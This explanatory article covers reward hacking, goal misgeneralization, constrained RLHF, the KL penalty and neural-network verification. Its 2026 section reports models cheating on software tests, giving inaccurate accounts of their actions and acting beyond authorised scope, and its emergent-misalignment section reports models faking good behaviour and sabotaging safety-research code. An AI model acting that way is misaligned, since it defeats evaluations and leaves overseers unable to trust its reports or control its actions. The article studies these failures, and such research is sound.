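In another experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the training method.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze, however, the agent kept heading for the top right corner until the training goals covered quite a large region around it. In each case the researchers knew which coincidence to remove, but a developer who has not noticed that the coin is always at the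 end would not know to move it.

### When the reward is not what people want

An agent that hacks its reward earns a high reward, unlike the CoinRun agent, which did badly once the coin moved. In a boat-racing game that researchers often cite, an agent went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track, because the power-ups gave points.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. The proxy is the reward that training uses, and the true reward measures what people want. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

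J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress during training but makes the result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can't randomize which rooms it cleans, because it never scores a set of rooms above another that is worth more to the owner.

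The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time scores, on average, 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the owner's reward. The policy that is worse for the owner therefore scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same is true of almost any two rewards. They considered the set of all stochastic policies, which are policies that may choose actions at random. Over that set, two rewards can be unhackable only if one is constant, valuing all policies equally, or both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both. Neither case helps a developer much, because a model can't learn anything from a constant reward, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is as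 hard to write as the true reward.

The proof depends on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so, again with later occurrences usually counting for less. Policies are therefore like points on a map, and each reward rises steadily in one compass direction. If the true reward rises towards the north and the proxy towards the north-east, a short step mostly east and slightly south raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Stochastic policies fill an area of the map without gaps, so such a step is always possible unless the two directions coincide or one of the rewards is the same everywhere on the map.

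If the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, a step in the harmful direction may not land on any of them. Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward and any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, some useful proxy is unhackable. But restricting the robot to policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because even a small region of policies has room for a harmful step. The KL penalty, which discourages a language model from moving far from its starting point, likewise limits the size of a harmful step without ruling it out.

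The guarantee is easiest to get when it covers only a few policies. One proof in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) covers only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the corrected reward. It doesn't cover the policies that training might pass through or stop at in between.

The theorem is about whether a harmful step exists, not how likely training is to take it. It also counts some harmless cases as hackable. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, but nobody needs to worry that training will miss that policy. Skalse and colleagues consider their definition arguably too strict for this reason. They report that when Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote faulty rewards for nine settings, optimising them led to hacking in five. In other experiments,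 the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise further.

In programming tasks, a wrong reward can be hard to distinguish from an underspecified one. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, point out that a model may get the same reward for solving a problem as for reading the tests that will check its answer. They treat reward hacking as a form of underspecification. That description is accurate when the two methods earn equal rewards, since something other than the reward must then determine which one the model uses. But if a model passes the tests 60% of the time by working honestly and every time by reading them, the reward favours reading them.

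### Cheating and overstepping in 2026

Developers met both problems in their most capable models in 2026. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. R&D World gives the three results that METR obtained:

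| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model and the same tasks. METR does not consider any of them robust, partly because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more. METR also had access to the model's unedited reasoning, which may have made cheating easier to detect, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The result shows that a pass on these tasks no longer reliably indicates that the model did the work, but not what in training led the model to cheat.

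In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions, and it went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model did worse in two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name the evaluations.

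Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another way, becoming less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. A reward for finished tasks would encourage persistence and might well discourage staying within scope, so this looks like a case of a proxy that captures only part of what people want. But OpenAI still had to investigate the cause of the regression, and the reports do not establish that a faulty reward was responsible.

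### Narrow training and broad changes

Training on one kind of task can also change behaviour that the objective never measured. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, some of the model's answers were hostile to humans or gave dangerous advice, although many others remained normal. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

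They also trained a model on insecure code that users had explicitly requested for a computer security class, and that model did not develop the broader problem. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. The difference seems to be what the examples implied about whoever was writing the answers. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, including in much smaller models, so it is not limited to code or to GPT-4o.

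The loss in these experiments covered only the answers in the training set. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged could achieve a low loss, and so could a model that has become more malicious in general.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) connected this effect to reward hacking. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behaviour and try to sabotage code for safety research, although nobody had trained it to do any of this.

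Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. The reward was the same with or without this instruction, so the reward alone cannot explain what the model learned from earning it. The researchers gave the model information on how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would succeed, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen in realistic training, but not how often it does.

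### Why training usually works

These failures are exceptions. The 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained were all about equally good at recognising ordinary photographs, though networks that had memorised the training set would also have satisfied the objective. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. Training is more likely to produce some minimisers than others, so the size of the set of minimisers cannot by itself explain how a network will behave.

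A common explanation is that training favours simple solutions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) argued that a network with randomly chosen weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. A function that recognises what thousands of examples have in common is often simpler than one that memorises each of them. Gradient descent can add its own bias. D'Amour and colleagues note that in one type of model, if training starts with all the adjustable weights at zero, it finds the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the data perfectly.

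That bias does not always favour what people want. The lending network, for example, started with both weights at zero and ended with 0.2 on income and 0.4 on postcode. The squares of these weights add up to 0.2, while those of the network that uses only income, with weights of 1 and 0, add up to 1. The preference for small weights therefore selects a network that relies mainly on postcode, because the postcode figures happen to be larger. Langosco and colleagues suggest that, for agents too, a substitute such as "move right" may be easier to learn than the intended goal. If so, a bias towards simplicity would help to explain both why most training succeeds and why the CoinRun agent missed the coin.

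Varied data is another reason for success, since each new kind of example rules out some of the unwanted networks. Developers also test models and discard those that fail, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so released models are a selected group. But testing selects only for what the tests measure, and D'Amour and colleagues found that doing well on one stress test was often a poor predictor of doing well on another.

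They see one advantage in underspecification. If many networks fit the data equally well, a developer can add a requirement and still find a network that fits. In a preliminary experiment, they retrained the kidney model without the time of day, and it predicted just as well on held-out patients. The original networks had relied on the time of day even though accurate prediction did not require it.

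## Penalties, limits and structural constraints in training

Developers can add a requirement to training as a penalty in the loss, a limit that training is meant to satisfy, or a restriction on the functions the network can compute. In each case they must choose a quantity that a computer can calculate, and any guarantee applies only to that quantity.

### How training enforces a limit

A constrained training problem is usually written as:

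minimise L(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ d

Here θ stands for the weights, L is the loss, C is a cost such as the average harmfulness of a model's answers, and d is the highest cost the developer will accept. Gradient descent can only lower a single number, so developers combine the two parts into an expression called the Lagrangian:

L(θ) + λ · (C(θ) − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative. Training alternates between updating the weights to lower the whole expression and adjusting λ. If the cost is above the limit, λ rises in proportion to the excess, so the next weight update puts more emphasis on the cost. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls towards zero.

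Suppose a network has a single weight w and a loss of (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, but the bank wants the weight to be at most 0.6. For any fixed λ, the Lagrangian is lowest at w = 1 − λ/2. Starting with λ = 0 and adding the excess to λ after each round gives these values:

| Round | Multiplier | Weight | Excess over 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
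| 3 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The multiplier approaches 0.8 and the weight approaches 0.6. The final multiplier is the rate at which the loss would fall as the limit is relaxed, so relaxing the limit by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.008. With an ordinary penalty, the bank would have to choose the 0.8 itself and find out afterwards which weight it produced.

The weight is above the limit in every round of this example, so stopping training early would produce a network that exceeds it. Large networks are less predictable, because developers estimate the constrained quantity from samples and the multiplier can overshoot. In general, nothing guarantees that training ends within the limit, so developers still have to measure the finished model.

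### Average limits and worst cases

These problems usually limit the average cost. A cost of 100 in one case in 1,000, with no cost in the others, averages 0.1, so it meets a limit of 0.1 just as a cost of 0.1 in every case does, even though permitting a rare disaster is very different from permitting a constant small nuisance.

A developer could instead use a chance constraint, which limits how often the cost exceeds some threshold. But a rule that allows violations in 1% of cases would also allow a violation in one case in 1,000, even if the cost in that case were a million. A limit on every case would exclude it. However, training samples only some of the cases, so it can't establish that there are no violations among the rest.

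### Safe RLHF

The standard example of constrained training for language models is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers ranked answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, so that harmful answers would tend to score above zero on the cost model and harmless ones below.

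The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or below. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead. Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If 999 answers cost −0.2 each and one costs 100, the average is about −0.1, which is within a limit of zero. In the second and third rounds of training, the researchers tightened the limit to −3, which left a margin, but the limit still applied only to the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each answer separately, so a harmless answer to one question cannot offset a harmful answer to another.

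The multiplier in Safe RLHF follows the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J

where J is a running estimate of how far the average cost is above the limit, and α sets the size of the change. With λ = 1, α = 0.01 and an excess of 5, the multiplier rises to about 1.05. Working with the logarithm keeps it positive. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that also handle images.

After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of answers to the researchers' own evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. The multiplier was only one cause of the drop, because each round also added new human labels, and the later rounds included prompts written to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, judged by GPT-4, isolates the multiplier's effect better. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate weights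 also did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

The limit applies to the cost model's scores, which are sometimes wrong. In the second and third rounds, the cost model correctly classified about 85% of test answers as safe or unsafe. Training against it can therefore reward harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless. This is a form of reward hacking that exploits errors in the cost model instead of the reward model.

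### Limits with a stated probability

Safe RLHF gives no probability that the finished model meets its limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test that does. They divide the prompts into two sets and train a candidate model on the first, with a stricter limit than they need. They then measure the candidate's cost on the second set and calculate an upper bound on its true average:

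sample average + t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test prompts, and t comes from a standard statistical table. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

Suppose a candidate's costs average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 3, the limit is zero, and the developer accepts a 10% chance of error. With 25 test prompts, the bound is about 0.29 and the candidate fails, but with 400 the bound drops to about −0.31 and it passes. The 10% is the chance that the procedure returns a model whose true average cost is above the limit, not the share of answers that may be harmful.

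This guarantee assumes that the test prompts are independent samples, that users will send the same mix of prompts after release, and that the sample average follows a normal distribution. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would break the second assumption. Rare, severe costs can break the third. For example, a model's answers might each have a cost of −0.05, except for one in 1,000 with a cost of 100. The model's true average cost is then about 0.05, which exceeds a limit of zero. But a test of 400 prompts has a 67% chance of including no severe cases, in which case every measured cost is −0.05 and the model passes. The procedure would therefore return this unsafe model far more often than the guaranteed maximum of 10%.

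The paper also describes a version that does not assume a normal distribution and needs only known lower and upper limits on the cost. It would handle this case correctly, but if costs can range from −0.05 to 100, certifying a model with a measured average of −0.05 would take about 4.6 million test prompts.

In 30 trials with a small model and an allowed error of 10%, the procedure never returned a model that was unsafe as measured by the cost model. These trials resampled the same data, so they were not independent. Thirty independent trials without a failure would be just enough to support a failure rate below 10%. In a separate comparison with one run of each method, the new procedure met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

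Later methods constrain something other than the average cost, or apply their constraints after training. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a 2026 successor called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also works during generation. It limits how often a model would give an invalid output if it answered the same input many times, and it can decline to answer when it can't establish that the limit is achievable. This comes closer to protecting an individual user than an average over all prompts does, but it requires a way to recognise invalid outputs. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets thresholds on two harmfulness scores and one uncertainty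 score, so it also depends on how accurate those scores are. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies chance constraints during fine-tuning.

### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes another penalty, for moving away from a reference model. The reference is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the distance:

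KL = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference assign to each. KL is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows quickly when the trained model often gives answers that are rare in the reference. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL, where the developer chooses β. The penalty is meant to keep the model's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, because its scores are less reliable on other answers.

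The best possible result of this training has an exact formula. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not change the objective, so r(y) − β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) has to be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Each answer's probability is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, scaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

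For example, suppose three answers have reference probabilities of 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001 and rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The third is an exploit, an answer that the reward model scores highly by mistake but is worth nothing to the user. With β = 2, the three products are 0.900 × 1.649 = 1.484, 0.099 × 2.718 = 0.269 and 0.001 × 148.4 = 0.148. They add up to 1.901, so the exploit's probability is 0.148 / 1.901, or about 8%. The table gives the results for other values of β and compares the average reward with the true value, counting the exploit as 0.

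| | First answer | Second answer | Exploit | Average reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| β = 4 | 86.8% | 12.3% | 0.9% | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| β = 2 | 78.0% | 14.2% | 7.8% | 1.84 | 1.06 |
| β = 1 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 87.4% | 8.89 | 0.16 |

A strong penalty lets the model improve slightly, because the second answer really is better than the first. As the penalty weakens, the average reward keeps rising while the true value falls sharply. Halving β from 2 to 1 squares the exponential factor, which raises the exploit's probability from 8% to 87%, so a developer who adjusts β in large steps could easily miss the point where the true value starts to fall.

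The calculation would be the same if the third answer were brilliant instead of worthless. The KL penalty applies to answers that are rare under the reference model, whatever the reason, so a penalty strong enough to suppress unknown exploits also suppresses unusual good answers. The penalty excludes an answer completely only if its probability under the reference model is exactly zero.

Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL near a target. In that case β acts like the multiplier in a constrained problem where the constraint is on the KL.

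### Reward errors with heavy tails

In the example, a large enough β keeps the exploit rare. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some reward errors no β is large enough. They treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of values above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, which makes extreme values rare but not negligible.

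If the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail, another model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. One way is to raise the total probability of answers with rewards above a high level t to 10/t, so that those answers contribute at least 10 to the average reward. The table compares the KL this requires when the reference model's probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and exp(−t) (a light tail).

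| Reward level t | New probability | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

As t increases, the KL required for the same gain in average reward falls almost to zero with the heavy tail but stays at about 10 with the light tail. The formula for the optimum doesn't work in the heavy-tailed case, because the sum needed to scale the probabilities is infinite for every β.

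If the true value has a light tail and the reward's heavy tail comes from the error, these models are hardly more useful than the reference despite their enormous rewards. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it normally does for language models. It shows that such models exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is less likely to find them than to keep increasing both the reward and the KL.

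More encouragingly, they also proved that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. In the three-answer example, the answer with the large error is also the worthless one, so the error and the value are related, and weakening the penalty did harm even without a heavy tail.

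To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used one of the models to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. The researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have taken a KL of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much KL. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the two models were small.

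In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues found that heavy optimisation of small reward models lowers the true value. If those reward models also had light tails, dependence between error and value probably explains the decline. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain how well this kind of training has worked.

### Alternatives to the KL penalty

The simplest alternative is to cap the reward, since a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail. In the three-answer example with β = 1, capping the reward at 3 lowers the exploit's probability from 87% to 0.6% and raises the better honest answer's to 23%. The cap works here because no honest answer deserves more than 3. Kwa and colleagues give the opposite case of a stock-trading agent, whose very large gains and losses are real. A capped reward would give the agent no reason to care about them.

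In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed comparing how often two models reach each situation, instead of comparing the probabilities of their actions. This can help when a small change in actions leads to very different situations. Kwa and colleagues point out that their own result still holds if KL is used to compare how often the models reach each situation. They also considered dropping the penalty and accepting any output whose reward is above a threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, a heavy-tailed error again leaves the accepted outputs no better than average as the threshold rises. Fixing the errors in the reward, or at least capping them, therefore seems more promising than finding another way to measure the distance between models.

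### Monotonic networks

A developer can also restrict the function a network computes. A monotonic network's output either never falls or never rises when a chosen input increases. For example, a bank might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

One way to guarantee this is to forbid negative weights on every path from income to the score. The ReLU never turns an increase into a decrease, so a higher income can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. The guarantee holds for every applicant, including those unlike any in the records, and does not depend on a multiplier converging.

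The restriction can reduce accuracy even when the true relationship is monotonic. A ReLU network without negative weights can only compute functions whose slope stays the same or increases. Suppose the correct scores for incomes of 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 0.8 and 1, so extra income matters less at higher incomes. The closest such a network can get is 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1, with an average squared error of 0.02, whereas an unrestricted network could fit all three scores exactly. Other designs avoid this problem. In one, a network computes a slope that is always positive, and the score is found by adding up that slope across the range of incomes. But any monotonic network will be less accurate if the real relationship sometimes reverses.

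### Lipschitz limits

A Lipschitz limit caps how fast the output can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

Developers can constrain a network so that the distance between any two outputs is at most K times the distance between their inputs. Each layer's weight matrix can stretch distances by at most a certain factor, and the ReLU doesn't stretch them. If two layers have factors of 2 and 3, the network's K is at most 6. Developers can therefore enforce the limit by scaling down the weights in each layer. The product of the factors is often much higher than the true K, because the differences that one layer stretches most may not be those that the next layer stretches most. This method can therefore restrict a network more than necessary.

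A limit makes it harder for a tiny change in an input to reverse a decision, but it reduces accuracy where the right answer changes quickly. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and their correct scores are 0 and 1, a network with K = 2 can separate their scores by at most 0.2. Scores of 0.4 and 0.6 then give the lowest total squared error, 0.16 for each applicant. Choosing K therefore means deciding how much accuracy near such boundaries to give up for stability.

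### Constraints on partial dependence

Partial dependence describes how a network's output changes, on average, with one input. To calculate it for postcodes, a bank would give every applicant in its records the same postcode, leave their other details alone, average the network's scores, and repeat this for other postcodes. People normally use partial dependence to explain a network that has already been trained, but *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) uses it to constrain training.

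In one method, the developer specifies the shape that the curve should have, such as a logarithm, and the loss includes the squared distance between the curve and that shape. This is called a constraint, but it is a penalty, used because the exact constraint was too hard to satisfy. If the developer knows only the curve's general shape, training can estimate details such as its height and steepness.

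In one experiment, networks predicted the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, and strength was supposed to rise with the logarithm of age. With only 25 to 100 training samples, the penalty reduced prediction error, most of all in the smallest sets, but the advantage disappeared with enough data. When the training data stopped at 15 days and the test used older concrete, applying the penalty at evenly spaced ages across the whole range helped greatly. The penalty helped little when applied only at ages in the training data, and with the fewest samples it made predictions worse than ordinary training did.

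So this constraint can improve accuracy if the added knowledge is right and data are scarce. When Claes and colleagues deliberately used the wrong curve, a square root instead of a logarithm, accuracy no longer improved within the training range, but the constraint still helped with older concrete. Training also takes longer, because calculating the curve requires running the network on many combinations of inputs.

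Opposite effects can cancel out in an average curve. If a bank has equal numbers of homeowners and renters, and a higher postcode figure raises every homeowner's score by the same amount that it lowers every renter's, the partial dependence on postcode is flat. A bank that required a flat curve would accept this network even though postcode affects every score.

### Constraints and the concepts a network uses

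All these constraints restrict what a network does. It is tempting to add that they leave open which concepts it uses, but the lending network shows that this is only partly true. In its records, the postcode figure is always twice the income figure, and each of these three networks fits them perfectly:

| Income weight | Postcode weight | Score never falls with income | Lipschitz constant K | Slope of partial dependence on postcode |
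|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0.22 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.4 |

The monotonic requirement doesn't distinguish between them, so it leaves the choice between income and postcode entirely open.

A Lipschitz limit of 0.5 leads to the wrong choice. It excludes the first two networks and keeps the one that relies mostly on postcode, which a preference for small weights also favours. The result could change with different units. A developer who added the limit only for stability would have unintentionally influenced which input the network uses.

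Requiring a flat partial dependence on postcode excludes every network except the first. The calculation combines incomes and postcodes that never occur together in the records, so it can separate two inputs that the loss can't. Claes and colleagues suggest that their method may therefore make a network use the named inputs rather than others correlated with them. It does in a network that only adds up weighted inputs, but in a more complicated network opposite effects can cancel, as they did for homeowners and renters.

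This works only because income and postcode are inputs. A network that reads X-rays receives the brightness of each pixel, and none of these inputs represents a tumour. A developer can limit how fast the network's output changes with the pixels, but can't require it to rise with the size of the tumour unless something first measures the tumour. For a language model, the cost limit and the KL penalty depend only on the probabilities of its answers. If two models have identical answer probabilities, they have the same cost and the same KL divergence, even if one refuses a request because it is dangerous and the other because it contains a particular word.

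## Proving that a network stays within stated bounds

A developer who trains a network under a penalty or a limit still has to check the result, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Cryptographic results indicate that a network can contain hidden behaviour that no practical amount of testing would find. Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, as in the proof that a postcode could move the lending network's score by at most 0.32. For a larger network, proving even a simple bound like that can take a great deal of computation.

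### Inputs, properties and counterexamples

A verification problem consists of a trained network, a set of allowed inputs, and a property that the output must have for every input in the set. For an image classifier, the set often contains every image whose pixel values differ from those of one photograph by at most a small ε, and the property, called local robustness, is that the label stays the same. A program called a verifier searches for a proof that the property holds or for a counterexample, an allowed input that breaks it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier finds neither in the time available, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

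Other properties cover far more inputs than those near one example. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and only five inputs, so researchers could state ten properties over whole ranges of flight conditions. Their first checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, still uses 186 of these checks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all of them in 2026, with a limit of about two minutes each. The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found counterexamples in the other 47.

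### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, runs the network on ranges instead of single numbers. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the high end of each input with a positive weight and the low end of each input with a negative weight. It does the opposite to find the lowest value, then applies the ReLU to both ends of the resulting range. For an applicant with an income figure of 1 and a postcode figure anywhere between 0 and 2, the lending network's weights of 0.53 and 0.16 give a score between 0.53 and 0.85. The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and the true output always lies within the final range.

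The range can be much too wide, however. Suppose a network computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

for x between 0 and 1. The two terms are the same number, so y is always 0. But the method works out a range of 0 to 1 for each term separately. The lowest possible difference between two numbers in that range is 0 − 1 = −1 and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1, so it returns −1 to 1. A verifier that relied on this method alone could not prove that y stays below 0.5. In a deep network, the excess width from one layer also widens the ranges in the next.

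The difficulty of a proof depends partly on how a network computes its function. A network that simply outputs 0 passes at once, but one that always reaches 0 through a more complicated calculation may not. One VNN-COMP benchmark exploits this by rewriting networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. Theoretical work discussed in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) shows that networks suited to interval bounds exist in principle, but that constructing them probably takes an exponential amount of computation.

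### Tighter bounds and case splitting

A zonotope describes a set of possible values and records which unknowns they share. For example, a value x between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Since x is never negative, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so x and ReLU(x) are both 0.5 + 0.5e. Subtracting one from the other gives exactly 0.

This works perfectly only if the ReLU's input keeps the same sign across the whole range, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains. If x runs from −1 to 1, the ReLU's graph bends at 0, and a zonotope has to enclose it between two parallel lines. The tightest such lines are 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Each ReLU's output can then lie anywhere in a band of height 0.5, and the analysis no longer captures the fact that both outputs lie at the same point in it. The computed difference therefore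 ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, which is better than the interval result but still too wide.

Splitting the problem at 0 removes the remaining error. When x is between −1 and 0, both terms are 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the zonotope is exact. The difference is therefore 0 for every x.

| Method | Range for y if x is from 0 to 1 | Range for y if x is from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
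| Zonotope | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Zonotope with a split at 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons can produce about 1.1 quadrillion cases, which would take a computer about 36 years to check at a million per second. Verifiers avoid most of this work with branch and bound, which calculates bounds for a case and splits it only if those bounds don't settle the answer. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, combines branch and bound with upper and lower lines whose slopes it adjusts to make the bounds as tight as possible.

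### Why the cost grows

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a stated bound is NP-complete. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up one such neuron for every condition outputs 0 only when its inputs solve the puzzle. A few more neurons can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such a network can output 0 would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

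This result concerns the worst case as problems grow, so it does not mean that every large problem is hard. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

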